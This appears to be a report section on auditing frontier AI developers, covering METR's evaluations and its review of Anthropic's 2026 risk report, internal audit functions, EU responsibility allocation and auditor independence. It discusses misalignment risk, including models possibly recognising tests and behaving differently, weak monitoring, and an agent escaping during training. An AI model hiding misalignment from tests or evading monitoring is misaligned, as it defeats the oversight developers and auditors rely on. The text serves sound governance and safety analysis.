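In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* found that most outside assessments used only public information and products. Developers who gave more access usually did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors published. Several contributors work for organisations, including METR, that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing. However, they placed their own profession's best work at the lowest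 level, which does not flatter it.

METR's June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 shows what an evaluator can establish with limited access. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks through the kind of connection customers use, with a little more information from Anthropic. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities. The evaluation was also not meant to test whether anyone at Anthropic would notice the model misbehaving.

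METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. In a June progress report, METR (2026) wrote that repeating such company-wide assessments looked much more promising for assessing misalignment risks than examining one model at its public release. METR was describing its own project to its funders, but the reasoning is sound because employees may use a powerful model for months before customers do.

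### Auditors inside the company

Companies can also build some of this scrutiny into their own organisation. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) proposes a unit that checks the company's controls and reports directly to the board. Listed companies, banks and public bodies commonly have one. A chief audit executive proposes an audit plan based on the company's main risks, and the board approves it. Reporting directly to the board matters because a product manager facing a deadline, or even a chief executive, might suppress a bad finding.

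Gomez and colleagues compare three levels of audit. The ratings are their own judgments:

| Level | What auditors check | How fast the evidence ages | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reflect real behaviour and filters stop harmful outputs | Fast | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, incident response and protection of the model's weights | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
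| Governance | Who can approve or block a release, and how warnings reach them | Slowly | Low | Low |

Model audits examine dangerous capabilities most directly, but a model that refuses every harmful request gives no protection against someone who steals its weights and removes the refusals. System audits can find that kind of weakness, as well as safeguards that have stopped covering what they should without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's latest risk disclosures, describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that detects dangerous content. Anthropic did not notice the gap at the time, and later revised its earlier rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who sent a harmless test request through the filter every month might have found the gap much sooner.

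These differences in ageing mean that auditors should audit most often whatever changes fastest. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that software continuously watch a model's behaviour and settings, with new releases and serious incidents triggering a review. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth at longer intervals. As in R-BED, a finding would lapse once an assumption behind it stopped being true.

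Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days. At that pace, a company that audits its models once a year will release about three more before the next audit. A yearly review of who may stop a release could stay accurate until the next one, but a new chief executive can quickly change who has that authority, so such changes should trigger a governance review too.

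More frequent audits take more of the developers' time, and each audit needs people who understand the technology. The company can employ these auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. With an in-house team, fewer people see the company's secrets, but the auditors depend on the company for their careers. Gomez and colleagues favour doing both, with an internal chief who brings in outside specialists and decides what each person needs to see.

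Organisation charts and policies are the least sensitive material, followed by internal reports, then interviews and incident records. Technical logs and code are the most revealing and the most dangerous to leak. A policy may require someone to read every alarm within an hour, but only the logs show whether anyone does, so an auditor cannot rely on policies alone. Compromises between access and confidentiality include time-limited access and clean rooms, which are closed environments where auditors can work on sensitive files without taking copies away.

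The European Union has given companies a reason to make these arrangements. Commitment 8 of its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers who at a provider is responsible for systemic risk, the large-scale risk posed by the most capable models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must allocate four responsibilities and describe the allocation in their safety frameworks. For the risk that an agent escapes during training, a company might do it like this:

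| Responsibility | Who might hold it | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee | Ask whether training is safe enough to continue |
| Ownership | The head of training | Keep the test environment closed |
| Support and monitoring | The safety team | Advise on safeguards and watch for escapes |
| Assurance | The chief audit executive | Check independently that the alarms and the shutdown work, and tell the board |

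The people responsible must also get enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the provider must promote a healthy risk culture. Computing power is easy to overlook, but an auditor can't repeat a safety test if the research teams have reserved every machine.

Gomez and colleagues interpret the code as requiring the provider to assess its risk processes and report the results to the board or a similar body, but letting it choose who does the work. The code does not require an internal audit department, so a company could give the job to a well-staffed independent unit or to one employee with little influence. The Commission's report adds a checklist for allocating the responsibilities, which it describes as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification.

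### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is among the most detailed safety arguments a developer has released. In one part, Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) was low as of July 2026. Its previous report had rated this risk "very low".

Anthropic's argument consists of eight claims. The company considers its models unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about. It considers severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely", and expects little harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain situations. It claims that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or situation-dependent misalignment,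 and are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the unnoticed, pervasive kind. It also claims that it has considered the right threats and that the risk from someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

The two ratings for unnoticed, pervasive misalignment show that the argument is most vulnerable there. If the safeguards are only somewhat likely to work, the argument relies mainly on the claim that no such misalignment exists. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken that claim.

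METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after the company's feedback and kept all its conclusions.

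The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

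METR agreed with the rating much more than with the reasoning behind it. The reason it found most convincing was the model's limited capability, which can keep risk low even when safeguards are weak. That reason will weaken as models improve, and the argument will have to rely more on safeguards and alignment training. It is hard to tell when this has happened, because METR's June tasks could not establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. METR did have other evidence on capability, including trends in earlier models and mistakes Mythos 5 made in difficult tasks.

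Anthropic announced a step to address the limited access five days before the review appeared, so it was not a reply to the criticisms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to redact some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

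Two METR publications of 5 November drew on much fuller access. They concern a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

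The companion publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes its absence more serious. Readers of the November assessment get a better-informed judgment than readers of the October review, but they have to take more of it on trust.

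### Who chooses, pays and answers for auditors

An auditor with good access may still have reasons to be lenient. New York's employers choose and pay their own bias auditors, and an AI developer could also look for the auditor most likely to give it a favourable report. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard contract terms to make this harder, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies. It also recommends a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

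Auditors would still depend on fees under these rules, so the paper calls for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. Customers could share the cost. If an audit of the city's provider cost €1 million, 200 public bodies could pay €5,000 each, and no single body could dismiss the auditor. But a city that refused to contribute could read the published result for free, so such a scheme would probably need a levy or a common purchasing rule.

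Anthropic's announcement states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still falls short. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where living with or dating someone at the audited firm would generally count as a conflict of interest, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

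METR's record is some evidence against the charge of leniency. In May, before the critical October review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. A friendly reviewer could still be gentler than a stranger in ways that no outsider would notice. The objection about authority is harder to answer. METR can publish a disagreement, but it cannot make Anthropic delay a model, and Gyges wrote a month before the new access began that the company could withdraw whatever it granted. A regulator with a legal right of entry would not have that weakness, though it would need to hire people with the same skills.

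Those people are scarce, so some of the proposals conflict. A two-year waiting period, for example, would keep a developer's former engineers from auditing when they knew its systems best. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors form consortia or subcontract parts of the work, so that a security firm and a group of alignment researchers could audit one company together. Anthropic already uses several evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Using more evaluators spreads the work but also increases the number of people who can leak a secret or make a mistake. All four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents took place in tests built by the same outside partner.

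Auditors' liability requires a similar balance. If an auditor could owe billions for a catastrophe it failed to predict, few would accept the job, and those who did might fill their reports with caveats. But an auditor that could never be held liable would lose little from a careless audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, provided that victims can still hold someone responsible. The developer would remain the obvious party to answer for its own model. Insurers could also encourage audits by charging unaudited companies more, but they and their regulators first have to settle which AI risks a policy covers.

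In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) questions the whole approach, because developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove in the way an accountant checks a company's stated cash against its bank balance. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra would have evaluators behave more like scientists, looking for new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can, so that other researchers could check their reasoning and judge how good the evaluators are.

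Publication also has a drawback. Cotra sees a benefit in competitors learning from published evidence, because they could copy a safeguard that works, but Anthropic made redactions for fear that they would learn how to build stronger models. Both can be right about different parts of the same report. A description of how well monitoring catches misbehaviour probably helps rivals less than details of how a company speeds up its research. Deciding what to publish is harder when the same measurement shows both risk and progress, as with automated AI research. A company that decides alone what to redact can resolve every doubt in favour of secrecy.

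### A trial outside the frontier companies

Most organisations that use AI will never host six evaluators in their offices. Kim and colleagues designed a procedure for these organisations and tried it on two real systems, one that labels documents for later processing at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance.

Assessors start with a matrix that shows who should be responsible for what at each stage, from deciding whether the system is worth building to monitoring it. They then interview leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities, with separate questions for each group. They also examine the data, the model and the test results. They rate both the work process and its results against a second matrix, which describes good practice at each stage. The last part is a report template with space for recommendations.

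In the fictional city, the head of the benefits office might tell an assessor that caseworkers always open the original documents, while a caseworker might say that this stopped in March, when two colleagues left. The assessor could check the access logs to see who is right. If the caseworker is, the assessor would rate the safeguard as weak, even if that month's sample of summaries contained no errors, and recommend either more staff or fewer manual checks.

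Kim and colleagues report that the procedure worked in both organisations and found problems specific to each system. In interviews, six experienced practitioners were broadly positive about it. The trials also showed that assessors need to adapt the procedure to the organisation and time it carefully. There is little to examine before the design is settled, and there may be no time to fix problems found just before launch.

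The evidence is preliminary because the researchers applied their own method, and the six practitioners judged how useful it looked without running a full assessment. Kim and colleagues did not test whether better working practices cause better results for the people affected, which they say would take long studies across many fields. An agency with excellent records could still allocate housing badly. The city could reasonably start by having two outside teams apply the method to the benefits system separately and compare their findings. If only one team discovers that caseworkers have stopped opening the originals, the city will know that the result depends heavily on who does the assessment.
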